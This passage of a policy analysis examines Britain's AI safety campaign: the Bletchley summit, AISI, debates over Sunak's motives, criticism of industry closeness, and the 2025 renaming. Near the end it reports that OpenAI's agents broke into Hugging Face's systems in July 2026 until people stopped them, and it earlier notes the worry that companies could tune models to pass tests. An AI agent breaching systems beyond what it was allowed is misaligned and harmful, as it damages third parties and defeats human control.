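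Some results would therefore very probably have happened without the United Kingdom. The G7 had started its work in May 2023, before Sunak announced his summit, and its code, unlike the Seoul commitments, has a system for companies to report on their compliance through the OECD. The EU would have regulated general-purpose models. The United States would have had some public body for testing AI, because NIST was already working on the risks. METR dates the first company safety policies to September 2023, so the leading developers had also begun before the Bletchley summit.

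The summit may still have affected the timing. The American vice president announced the American institute at the embassy in London on the summit's opening day, which is hard to explain unless the summit had set the deadline. It could also have set the deadline for the executive order, though the White House had been drafting the order for months and would have signed it eventually. Britain gets credit for bringing American policy forward by weeks or months, but not for the policy itself.

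The Seoul commitments probably gained more time. EU and California rules would eventually have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but those rules came into force only in 2025 and 2026, while the Seoul deadline was February 2025. The commitments also brought in companies that had less reason to act, such as Naver and G42, which both published frameworks. The frameworks are so vague that it is unclear whether they made the companies' models any safer.

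Documents that Britain did not help draft offer little evidence that other governments learned from it how to describe the risks of advanced AI. California's law refers to "frontier" developers, but the word need not have come from the Bletchley summit. American companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, two months before Britain put the word into the name of its taskforce, and the British government was probably borrowing it too. EU officials chose a different term, "systemic risk".

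Of all the results, the early agreement with China depended most clearly on Britain. A policymaker who knew the G7 talks told CSIS that the G7 planned to start with like-minded allies and work outward, so China would have joined that process late, if at all. The United Nations offered another route. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, though it was about using AI for sustainable development. Without Bletchley, China and the United States would probably still have agreed to a common text on AI within a year or so, but it would have been more like the New Delhi declaration.

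The summit series, the Report and the Network also owe their existence largely to Britain. Another government could have started each of them, but none was trying to in 2023, and the Network grew directly out of a summit that Britain co-hosted. Britain's influence on the spread of institutes is less certain. Japan, Canada and Singapore cooperate closely with Washington and might well have copied an American institute. But the American institute was smaller than AISI, had a narrower task, and changed its name and priorities within two years. Without AISI's example, there would probably be fewer institutes today, and they would do less.

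## The view that Brexit and national advantage drove the policy

When Britain took up AI safety in 2023, several commentators attributed the decision to Brexit. They argued that Britain, having left the European Union three years earlier, needed something to lead, and that no country yet led on AI safety. On this reading, ministers cared more about British standing than about the dangers of AI. The rival explanation is that ministers and their advisers came to believe in the spring of 2023 that the technology was dangerous, and acted on that belief. Both explanations can be partly true, but they have different implications for how long Britain will persist once the campaign requires sacrifices, and for how far other governments should trust it.

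### A country in search of a subject

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, fifteen months after Britain left the EU. British companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to obey the Act, but British ministers had no vote on it. Chatham House described the "Brussels effect", by which companies accept the EU's strict rules to get access to its huge market, and asked whether there could be a "London effect". It thought Britain would have to rely at first on bringing people together and setting an example. One would expect a country in that position to choose a summit and a testing institute.

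Brexit also kept Britain out of the Trade and Technology Council, where American and EU officials discussed technology policy. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* noted Britain's absence when Sunak visited Washington in June 2023. The month before, American and EU officials had met in Sweden without Britain to discuss rules for AI, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK in His Meeting With Biden* (2023). An AFP report carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA, *Sunak announces first AI summit, pitching UK role from US* (2023), said Sunak was waging an "often uphill battle to show the UK's post-Brexit relevance".

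The government had been seeking an advantage in science and technology since at least 2021, when its review of foreign and defence policy, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, set the aim of making the country a "science and tech superpower" by 2030. A House of Lords committee asked in the title of its report on the policy whether this was more than a slogan. Ministers replied in March 2023 with the *Government response to "Science and technology superpower"* (2023).

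That same month they published the UK government's *International Technology Strategy* (2023), which set a target for the government's own polling to show by 2030 that Britain "is seen as" one of the top three science and technology nations. Because the target measured reputation, Britain could meet it without doing better science. On AI, ministers promised to shape global governance "in line with UK values and priorities" and called the country a "global superpower" in the technology.

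In June 2023 Bloomberg reported that Sunak hoped to establish a global AI watchdog in London. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Two days later the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act.

Sunak's use of the word "geographical" is probably the best single piece of evidence for this view. The location of a regulator's offices makes no difference to anyone's safety. A prime minister who cared only about the danger would have been content with Geneva, and might even have preferred Washington, since most of the companies are American. Sunak wanted Britain, and he said so to an audience he was also asking to start and fund businesses there. He presented safety research, the summit and AI in public services as three parts of one plan to make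 Britain "the best country in the world for tech".

Supporters of the summit also saw the national benefit, and saw nothing wrong with it. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, saw considerable advantages for Britain in leading on AI safety and no obvious downsides. He called it something of a coup for Sunak, because at the height of the Brexit crisis few people would have expected the world to let Britain take the lead.

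### Four motives

"National advantage" covers at least four motives, and each should have led Britain to behave somewhat differently.

| Motive | What it should have led Britain to do | When interest should have faded |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Choose a field where it could come first, and take visible credit | Once another country took the lead |
| A middle position between Washington and Brussels | Stay on good terms with both and copy neither | Once it had to take sides |
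| Investment by AI companies | Keep rules light and avoid quarrels with the companies | Once talk of danger put investors off |
| A prime minister's legacy | Get results before the election, under his own name | Once he left office |

Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, two scholars of status-seeking, argued in 2010 that a state unhappy with its rank can imitate the states above it, compete with them directly, or find a new field in which it might come first. The last option fits Britain well, because in early 2023 hardly any government was working on the safety of frontier models, and Britain had Google DeepMind and several of the world's best universities.

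Britain's later actions fit a desire for status less well. By the first day at Bletchley Park, it had lined up South Korea and France as the next hosts. It gave a scientist in Montreal the final say over the Report and let anyone use its testing software for free. In 2025 it also removed "Safety" from AISI's name, giving up a brand it had built. Status may still have been a motive, since generosity can also earn a country respect, but a government that mainly wanted credit would have kept more of these things for itself.

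The idea of Britain as a go-between is older than its interest in AI safety. In 2021 Robin Niblett, then the director of Chatham House, proposed that Britain stop trying to be a miniature great power and become a broker of solutions to global problems. Two years later Chatham House saw Britain trying to mediate between the United States, China, the EU and the technology companies. The Institute for Government thought post-Brexit Britain would want to offer a flexible alternative to a "rules-bound EU", but that this alternative would have less influence because Britain was outside the larger market.

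AISI has benefited from this middle position. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described it as respected in both Washington and Brussels. But CEPA also noted that AISI's partnership with the American government builds on the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing network of five English-speaking countries to which the EU does not belong. Britain was therefore always closer to the United States. It was hardly acting as a broker in 2025 when, like the United States, it declined to sign the Paris statement, which the EU signed.

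Attracting investment is the least convincing of the four reasons for starting the campaign. Britain already had a light-touch policy on AI, and publicly warning that AI might kill people was an unlikely way to attract the companies building it, even if they were giving the same warning. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after the companies promised "early or priority access" to their models, British negotiators asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network and the most valuable thing these companies own. A government that mainly wanted to please the companies would not have made this request, which they refused outright.

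The government then dropped the request after realising that it could run its tests through a chat interface, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They concluded that it was better to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them and risk AISI's access. TIME also pointed out that Starmer's government had an economic reason not to upset companies that could build up a local industry or take it away. In February 2025 the government renamed AISI and at the same time signed an agreement with Anthropic on public services. Meyer (2025) reported both under the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*. The wish for investment probably did more to limit how hard Britain pushed for AI safety than to make it push at all.

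Concern for his legacy may also have motivated Sunak, who had to hold an election by January 2025 and was far behind in the polls. The Institute for Government thought the effort he put into the summit suggested he had "one eye on his legacy" and was perhaps also thinking about his own future, since some people expected him to look for a role in Silicon Valley. He now advises Microsoft and Anthropic.

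However, AI safety made little sense as a way to win votes. It was not among the five priorities that Sunak set out for voters at the start of 2023. Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, reports that Sunak regretted not speaking to the country more about the coming change, which suggests that he had not tried to campaign on it. Elliott also thinks that Sunak's early work on AI has left him with "something of a legacy", so the policy made more sense if he wanted a place in history than if he wanted a second term.

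### What ministers believed in spring 2023

Two accounts of Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023 differ on who raised the alarm. Sunak gave his in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Microsoft's podcast Tools and Weapons. He recalled the three men telling him that AI was improving faster than even they had expected, and that political leaders would have to deal with new risks during their time in office. In his account, he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day that they had to do something, and this led to the summit.

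TIME, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reported that Sunak raised the risks himself. After a polite discussion of what AI could do for the economy, he surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed the extinction statement. He also invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

Neither account is fully reliable. Sunak was speaking three years later, as a paid adviser to a company whose head had attended the meeting. The timing in the account from TIME's sources is doubtful, because the statement came out a few days after the meeting. Sunak may have known of it in advance, or the sources may have combined two conversations. But in both accounts he was worried about the risks before he bid to host a regulator, which supports the view that his belief in them was real.

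In March 2023, two months before Sunak met the three company heads, ministers promised a "proactive approach to AI safety and existential risks" in the International Technology Strategy. They also committed to starting an international dialogue on the risks of AI, with general AI systems as their example. Somebody in government was therefore already concerned, and Sunak's account of a policy formed overnight is too simple. But the strategy was meant to increase British influence, and it also contained the target on how the world sees British science. Sunak himself recalled wanting Britain to be well positioned in AI before he met the company heads. These documents show no moment when the government worried about the danger without also considering national advantage.

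Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser on AI, was much blunter. The day before Sunak arrived in Washington in June, Clifford said on television that AI could help create bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks that might "kill many humans" within two years. Nothing of the kind had happened by June 2025. But the prediction was specific enough to embarrass him if it proved wrong, and someone interested only in prestige or investment would probably have been vaguer and more cheerful.

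The timing of the policy is the best general argument that belief in the risks drove it. Britain had been outside the EU since 2020 and had wanted to be a science superpower since 2021, so Brexit and that ambition alone cannot explain why its policy changed in 2023. The new factor that spring was a series of warnings from people who built the technology. In *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), the law firm Stephenson Harwood described Sunak's June speech as a further move away from putting innovation first, in response to growing concerns about safety.

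A defender of the Brexit view can answer that the opportunity was also new. ChatGPT had made AI the subject that every government wanted to discuss, so leading on it could now bring prestige. This reasonably explains why Britain would want to lead on AI, but it explains much less well why Britain chose catastrophic risk. AI in medicine or schools would have been an easier subject, and more popular with investors and voters.

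Sunak's later remarks have raised doubts about his sincerity. In November 2025 he told a Bloomberg columnist that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", and Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, took this as a considerable softening of his position. But Sunak had already said in October 2023, a week before the summit, that Britain should not rush to regulate. He has moved from wanting to delay regulation to opposing it, but he never favoured the strict rules that a reader of Olson's column might imagine. He may have believed in the danger and trusted companies and voluntary tests to deal with it.

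### The hard cases

Some of the evidence fits both explanations. When Sunak launched AISI, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* combined a plan to test for the loss of human control with the hope of Britain becoming "the home of AI safety". A government seeking prestige would write like that, but so would a frightened one that had to justify the expense to taxpayers. Sunak's meeting with the company heads is the best evidence of his alarm, but within two weeks he told reporters in Washington that it proved Britain was leading. He also wanted a summit within six months, perhaps because he faced an election or perhaps because he thought time was short.

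The invitation to China looks like a better test, since it drew political opposition. Liz Truss and other Conservatives objected, and Baines's *The AI Safety Summit* also mentions reported resistance from other countries. On the podcast, Sunak called leaving China out "the path of least resistance" and said hardly anyone would have objected. He discussed the question with Biden, as well as the US secretary of state and the national security adviser, before deciding to invite China.

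Sunak's invitation to China is evidence against the idea that he was trying to please his own party, but it does not show whether fear of AI or ambition motivated him. Someone worried about the danger would invite China, but so would a host who wanted status, because he would want both superpowers to attend. Martin also thought that no set of principles could be called global without China's signature. Sunak's decision to limit some sessions to like-minded countries does not settle the question either, because he had security reasons for it under both explanations.

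AISI's budget is more informative about the government's motives. A government that wanted recognition for leading on AI safety could have had it quite cheaply, with a summit, a small institute and a good press office. The Associated Press reported that the United States spends roughly an eighth as much on its equivalent of AISI, so Britain could have claimed first place by spending slightly more than the Americans. AISI's budget makes sense mainly for a body that intends to test models properly, and much of its work is confidential and so brings the government no public credit.

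The negotiations that TIME describes also suggest that British officials wanted accurate test results. They worried that a company could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to pass them, so they got the companies to agree not to keep logs of AISI's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. Hardly anyone outside the talks would have noticed if the officials had given way on these terms, which mattered only for the accuracy of the results.

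Status cannot be ruled out as a motive even here, because expertise brings influence, and other governments respect AISI because it is good at its job. But a country that seeks status by doing difficult work well, much of it in private, acts almost exactly as it would if it were worried about AI safety.

Labour's decision to keep AISI is strong evidence against legacy as the main explanation, at least for policy after July 2024. Starmer had no reason to protect the legacy of the opponent he had defeated. Sunak said on the podcast that the new government also kept some of the team that had organised the summit, to retain their expertise and relationships. In July 2025, months after AISI had changed its name, it launched a research fund of over £15 million for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI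 Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic among the fund's partners. Alignment is directly relevant to loss of control, the most speculative of the risks that Sunak had listed and the hardest to convince voters about.

But continuity also has more ordinary explanations. Governments seldom close a small body that works, and Labour wanted Britain to have standing in the world as much as the Conservatives did. The department described the alignment fund as "further cementing the UK's position as a world leader in AI". Elliott reports that Sunak gave Starmer's government credit for taking the agenda forward, and that he appeared with David Lammy in Delhi to promote Britain to an audience of AI leaders. Such praise between parties is weak evidence of motive, because politicians who agree on the danger would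 offer it as readily as politicians who agree on the national interest.

Andy Burnham's time in office has since come close to a second test of the two explanations. When he took office in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). The same article cites a writer at UnHerd who thought it had taken a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI to get him "truly exercised" about it. Burnham read from the letter at a hearing on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI had told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development, though how far it would go was "highly uncertain".

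An expert warning had again moved a prime minister to speak out, and commentators again saw a bid for standing. The Guardian's Robert Booth thought Burnham would try to position Britain as a "powerbroker", like Harold Macmillan between Kennedy and Khrushchev. The letter cannot be the whole explanation, because Burnham had already chosen AI as the theme of Britain's G20 presidency in September. But his warning came from the government's own institute, AISI, whereas the one that alarmed Sunak had come from the companies. If advice from AISI, which Sunak set up, now shapes what his successors believe about AI, the original motives for the policy matter less each year.

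The wish for international standing probably explains why Britain was looking for an issue to lead on, why it wanted to host a regulator, and why it advertised the results so heavily. It does not explain the timing, the choice of such a gloomy subject, or the care officials took over tests that few people would see. The simplest explanation for those is that the people in charge were worried about the risks of AI.

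### What the mixture of motives changes

Mixed motives are normal and are little evidence of whether Sunak was sincere. Finnemore and Sikkink found both conviction and interest in many norm entrepreneurs, and a minister can believe a danger is real while enjoying the attention that comes from warning about it. Sincerity would not make the policy right either. Whatever the government's motives, testing frontier models is useful if they are dangerous and wastes money if they are not.

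Motives matter much more for whether Britain continues the policy. Having several can help, because a policy with supporters in the foreign ministry, the Treasury and Downing Street survives when any one of them loses interest. Sunak's desire for a legacy stopped being a motive when he left office, but the government maintained the budget.

Mixed motives become a problem when they call for different policies. Holding a summit in 2023 served both Britain's desire for status and its fear of AI. But the desire for investment will conflict with that fear whenever a safety measure would drive a company away, and the desire for status will conflict with it whenever the useful work is out of public view or an ally dislikes it. Britain gave way over the model weights, but it could run its tests without them. The episode therefore showed that the companies had more bargaining power, but not what the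 government would do if they refused something it needed.

Other governments have to judge Britain's motives by its behaviour. The bid to host the regulator was a mistake in this respect, because it tied the claim that the danger was real to the claim that London was the place to deal with it. Anyone who disliked the second claim then had a reason to doubt the first. The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit* recorded doubts that a "midsize country" was best placed to be the world's AI referee, and said that Sunak "bristled" when asked about it. The Institute for Government thought that other countries had "humoured" Britain's aspirations to global leadership as much as embraced them.

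Britain did better when it shared its tools and expertise freely. Burnham has now offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A government that suspects Britain of seeking advantage can download Inspect, run the same tests on any model it has access to, and see whether it gets the same results. It cannot check findings that AISI keeps confidential, so its opinion of British motives still affects whether it trusts them.

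## The view that the agenda was too narrow and too close to the companies

Many trade unions, human rights groups and academics argued that Sunak's focus on catastrophic risks drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing to workers, minorities and the public. They also objected that the companies he meant to oversee had helped to set his agenda.

### The open letter and the Harris speech

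On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, Britain's main federation of trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla. The title of Connected by Data's press release summarises their complaint: *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023).

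The signatories called the summit a "closed door event", preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They said people were already being harmed by employers who used algorithms to sack workers, lenders who profiled applicants by postcode, and police forces that used discredited software to predict crime. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions.

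The letter's last argument, that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", deserves more attention than its complaint about remoteness. It does not dismiss future risks, and it is plausible, since a state that cannot check an algorithm for deciding benefit claims will probably struggle to check a far more capable system.

Kamala Harris made a related case at the American embassy on 1 November, in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Besides the man who loses his health insurance, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she said could endanger the existence of humanity and required global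 action. She therefore wanted to widen Britain's agenda rather than replace it. She also warned that without regulation some technology companies put profit before the public. But the next day, in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), she praised Sunak for bringing companies and governments together.

The objection continued after the summit. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks matter but criticises two schools of thought that stress them: longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations, and effective altruism, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. AlgorithmWatch thinks both receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. On this view, the agenda was narrow because the people who set it were close to the companies.

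### Advisers with interests in AI

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, he had investments in four companies whose work fell directly within its scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said he would sell such holdings. According to the government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 price, so he gained nothing from any later rise, and arranged to make no personal profit from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to take no part in its investment decisions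 on companies within AISI's scope.

These terms are fairly strict, but they deal with money, and no contract can remove the outlook that a career in technology investment may give someone.

There is less public evidence about Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives in the summit preparations. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that its investors included two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who by the time of the summit ran Google DeepMind and Inflection respectively. Clifford was therefore preparing a summit on AI companies while the heads of two of them were reportedly investors in his firm, though he had taken a sabbatical from it.

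The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, updated in February 2025, sets out detailed safeguards for his later job as Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities, including a ban on new investments in AI companies, but lists none for his summit role. The government may well have agreed some in 2023, but the public cannot check them as it can Hogarth's. The document also lists a stake in Helsing, a defence AI company that attended the summit, but gives no date for when Clifford acquired it.

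Several of the taskforce's researchers had also worked in the industry. Computer Weekly quoted the taskforce's claim to have hired people with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, and at non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

The Byline Times article presented an investigation by The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group, which alleged that private interests and effective altruism risked unduly influencing the taskforce. The investigators noted that Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the institute of Yoshua Bengio, one of the taskforce's advisers. Another adviser, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and effective altruist funders had supported several of the people involved. DSIT did not answer the investigators' questions. The investigators did not identify any decision that an adviser had influenced in a company's favour.

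The allegation also implies an awkward alliance between people who fear that AI could kill everyone and companies that want to sell it. The Citizens answered that large companies gain when attention moves away from their present conduct, and when new rules keep smaller rivals out of the market. Ciaran Martin, though he defended the summit for the Blavatnik School of Government, also warned that rules could entrench the dominant companies. But Britain passed no binding law on frontier models, so it created no such barrier. Instead, the government tested the companies' models and left release decisions to them, which suited them better than a licensing system would have.

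### The companies' place at the summit

The government's list of attendees included fewer companies and industry bodies (40) than academic and civil society organisations (46). Half of the industry group had headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list included no trade union, so the unions' complaint that they were excluded was accurate.

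When each group was consulted matters more than how many people took part. Sunak's representatives held talks with leading AI companies as early as they did with governments. Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups, and the government and its partners organised 24 events. According to the government's summary of these events, participants broadly agreed with the risks on the summit's agenda but also raised disinformation, bias, jobs and the danger that complex rules would favour the biggest companies. By then, ministers had already published the summit's objectives. The companies clearly had better access than the unions, although this does not prove that they wrote the agenda.

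Two of the critics who signed the letter, Mozilla and the American research group AI Now Institute, also had places at Bletchley. On the second day Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told government leaders and company executives that a handful of private actors risked entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions. She traced that dominance to their accumulation of data, computing power, talent and capital.

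The image people remembered was of Sunak interviewing Elon Musk for 50 minutes on the evening of 2 November, before an audience of business leaders at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London (LBC's *Sunak branded 'out of touch' for saying people should give up pay* (2023)). Musk owned the social network X and had founded xAI, one of the companies at the summit. The New Statesman, whose writer was in the room, reported that X had exclusive broadcast rights and called the interview fawning. A Labour MP, Daniel Zeichner, later told Sunak that the "world cringed", and Sunak defended the interview (The Independent's *Sunak defends Elon Musk interview*). Even Martin thought the interview was a silly decision.

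The New Statesman's writer mentioned the theory that Sunak was trying to get a job in technology, but thought it more likely that he wanted Musk's help with voters. Sunak's later paid roles at Anthropic and Microsoft made the theory look more plausible. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic role, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in the hope of getting it. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the role as a reward. As prime minister he had never met the company alone, and he planned to give his fee to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

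The committee accepted that some of Sunak's policies could be seen as benefiting a company such as Anthropic, and that people might reasonably worry about unfair access to government. It barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until July 2026, two years after he left office. The jobs and the flattering interview happened, but it remains speculation that he struck a bargain with the companies.

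### Who was missing

The complaint about exclusion also applied to countries. Besides Britain, the list of attendees named 27 governments.

| Region | Governments |
|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
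| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| North America | Canada, the United States |
| Latin America | Brazil |

Chile was not on the list but agreed to the Declaration. No government from North Africa, Central Asia, Central America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands attended, and India was the only one from South Asia. The European Commission, the United Nations and several other international bodies attended, but they could not represent the roughly 165 absent states.

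The government correctly claimed that the signatories represented most of the world's population, but India and China alone account for over a third of it, so the population share does not show how many governments had a say.

Their absence mattered because countries without frontier companies have different interests. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister, used the opening session to ask for AI to be available to the public under open-source terms. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a discussion on unpredictable advances, reported his group's worry that people could misuse large open models. Both had a point. For a country that cannot afford to build its own model, a free one may be the only kind it can control, so limits on open release would hurt it more than the United States.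 Martin predicted that Nigeria, Brazil and India would not simply go along with what looked like an Anglo-American discussion. India proved him right in 2026, when it hosted its own summit and made access to AI the main subject.

### The case for a narrow summit

Defenders of the summit argue that a broader one would have agreed on less. For example, the letter's signatories wanted action on "authoritarian biometric surveillance", and China would very probably not have accepted commitments on that. Governments named bias and privacy in the Declaration but promised almost nothing about them. The need for agreement is a sound reason for leaving surveillance off the agenda, but not for leaving out the unions, whose presence would not have stopped China from signing.

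Britain also needed the companies because they had most of the expertise, while DSIT had almost none in mid-2023. Baines argued that technology companies, not governments, had the "practical firepower", and credited Britain with openly recognising this when the EU, the UN and the United States had only consulted the companies. The companies' expertise justifies asking their engineers how models work, but it is a weaker reason to give their chief executives a privileged role in deciding which harms matter. A union, for example, will usually know more than a chief executive about how an algorithm affects warehouse staff.

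The government's decision to leave present harms to other international bodies and to domestic policy is easier to defend as foreign policy than as domestic policy. A summit on those harms might well have duplicated the work of the OECD and the Council of Europe. At home, Britain relied on its existing regulators, and the March white paper gave no new rights to workers sacked by an algorithm. The Biden administration showed in the week of the summit that a government could address both present harms and the risks of advanced models. Harris's speech covered safety testing for those models and a scheme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals.

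### Did other work lose money or attention?

To show displacement, critics would need to find work on present harms that shrank because of the campaign on catastrophic risk. The letter's signatories named no programme that had lost money to the taskforce. Its initial £100 million might otherwise have gone to any part of the science budget, and there is no particular reason to think it would have funded work on discrimination or workers' rights. Funding for work on present harms was also growing elsewhere. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million, more than the taskforce had at its launch, to causes that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

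Attention is harder to measure, and here the critics have a better case. Sunak spent a good deal of his limited time as prime minister on the summit. Martin supported the event but shared the worry about finite effort. However, a parliamentary committee told Hogarth and other witnesses in 2023 that it wanted to examine "the here and now" (UK Parliament), and the letter received wide attention partly because there was a summit to criticise.

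AISI is the clearest example of a broad promise that narrowed. On the eve of the summit, the government said the new institute would examine social harms such as bias and disinformation along with cyber and biological risks. AISI later ran a very large study of AI persuasion, but the government dropped bias from its remit in 2025, as The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* reported. By then a new government with different priorities was in office, so the change is doubtful evidence against Sunak's choice of subject in 2023.

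On balance, the evidence better supports the charge that Britain neglected the present harms of AI than the charge that its work on frontier models displaced efforts to address them. Britain could have done more about present harms without spending less on frontier models, and AISI's existence did not prevent this.

The two agendas may also need some of the same tools. Martin saw the dangers of AI as largely separate problems, which counts against the letter's idea of common foundations, but he also wanted the makers of insecure systems to be liable for them. Such a rule could help people harmed by faulty algorithms today, and would give developers a reason to be careful with more dangerous models later.

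### What the incidents of 2026 change

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had been one of the companies at Bletchley and had not agreed to be a target. The break-in was a present harm, and after it, it is difficult to describe the loss of control over AI systems as mere speculation, as the letter's signatories had done less than three years earlier.

The incident is much weaker evidence for the complete loss of control that Sunak described, because people stopped the agents. It also does not show that his summit was a useful response, since the summit did not prevent the incident.

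The break-in also has no bearing on whether lenders treat applicants fairly or whether unions deserved a seat. Nor does it change the harm to someone who lost a job to a faulty algorithm in 2023. It gives some support to the complaint about closeness to industry, because the agents belonged to a leading developer that was testing its own models. Britain had asked such companies to accept outside tests but had left them to decide how to contain their systems.

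## The 2025 renaming: retreat or change of emphasis

In one week in February 2025, Keir Starmer's government declined to sign the Paris AI summit statement, changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security", and made an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Critics said Britain was abandoning the role it had claimed at Bletchley Park, while ministers replied that AISI's work would stay the same.

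"Retreat" could mean that Britain stopped using the word "safety", stopped examining harms to society such as bias, or stopped pressing other governments on catastrophic risk. It could have done any one of these without the others, and only the last would have ended the campaign that Sunak began.

### From the Action Plan to the deal with Washington

The change of tone began before the Paris summit. Within days of the July 2024 election, Labour asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's former adviser, to write what became the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In it, Clifford counted Britain's leadership on AI safety among its existing assets and argued that the country now had to lead in building and using AI as well. In its response on 13 January 2025, the UK government (2025) promised new data centres and much more public computing power. It also agreed to keep expanding AISI and said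 it intended to give the institute a basis in law. *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, called the plan a significant break with Sunak's policy because safety and security no longer featured prominently, but added that Labour had not abolished any of the existing safety work.

The Paris summit followed on 10 and 11 February. On 13 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a memorandum. The next day, the government published the memorandum and Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy.

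The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and has no legal force. The two sides planned to explore how AI could help people find government information and services, and Anthropic was to continue its research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Anthropic later announced that the department had chosen it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. In July ministers published a similar agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025).

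These agreements strengthened the complaint that Britain was too close to the companies. Kyle was now responsible both for testing Anthropic's models and for getting the company's help with public services, which gave his department a reason to avoid quarrelling with it. AISI has still published unflattering findings about Anthropic's models since the agreement.

On 18 September the British and American governments signed a technology deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. In the AI section of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, they planned to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. Their two institutes were to share a mission "to promote secure AI innovation". The word "safety" appears only in the section on nuclear energy. But the institutes' tasks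 were familiar: developing good measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff.

### Why Britain refused to sign in Paris

A government spokesperson told the BBC that the UK "agreed with much of" the statement but did not sign because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street also said the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security". BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also quotes this denial: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

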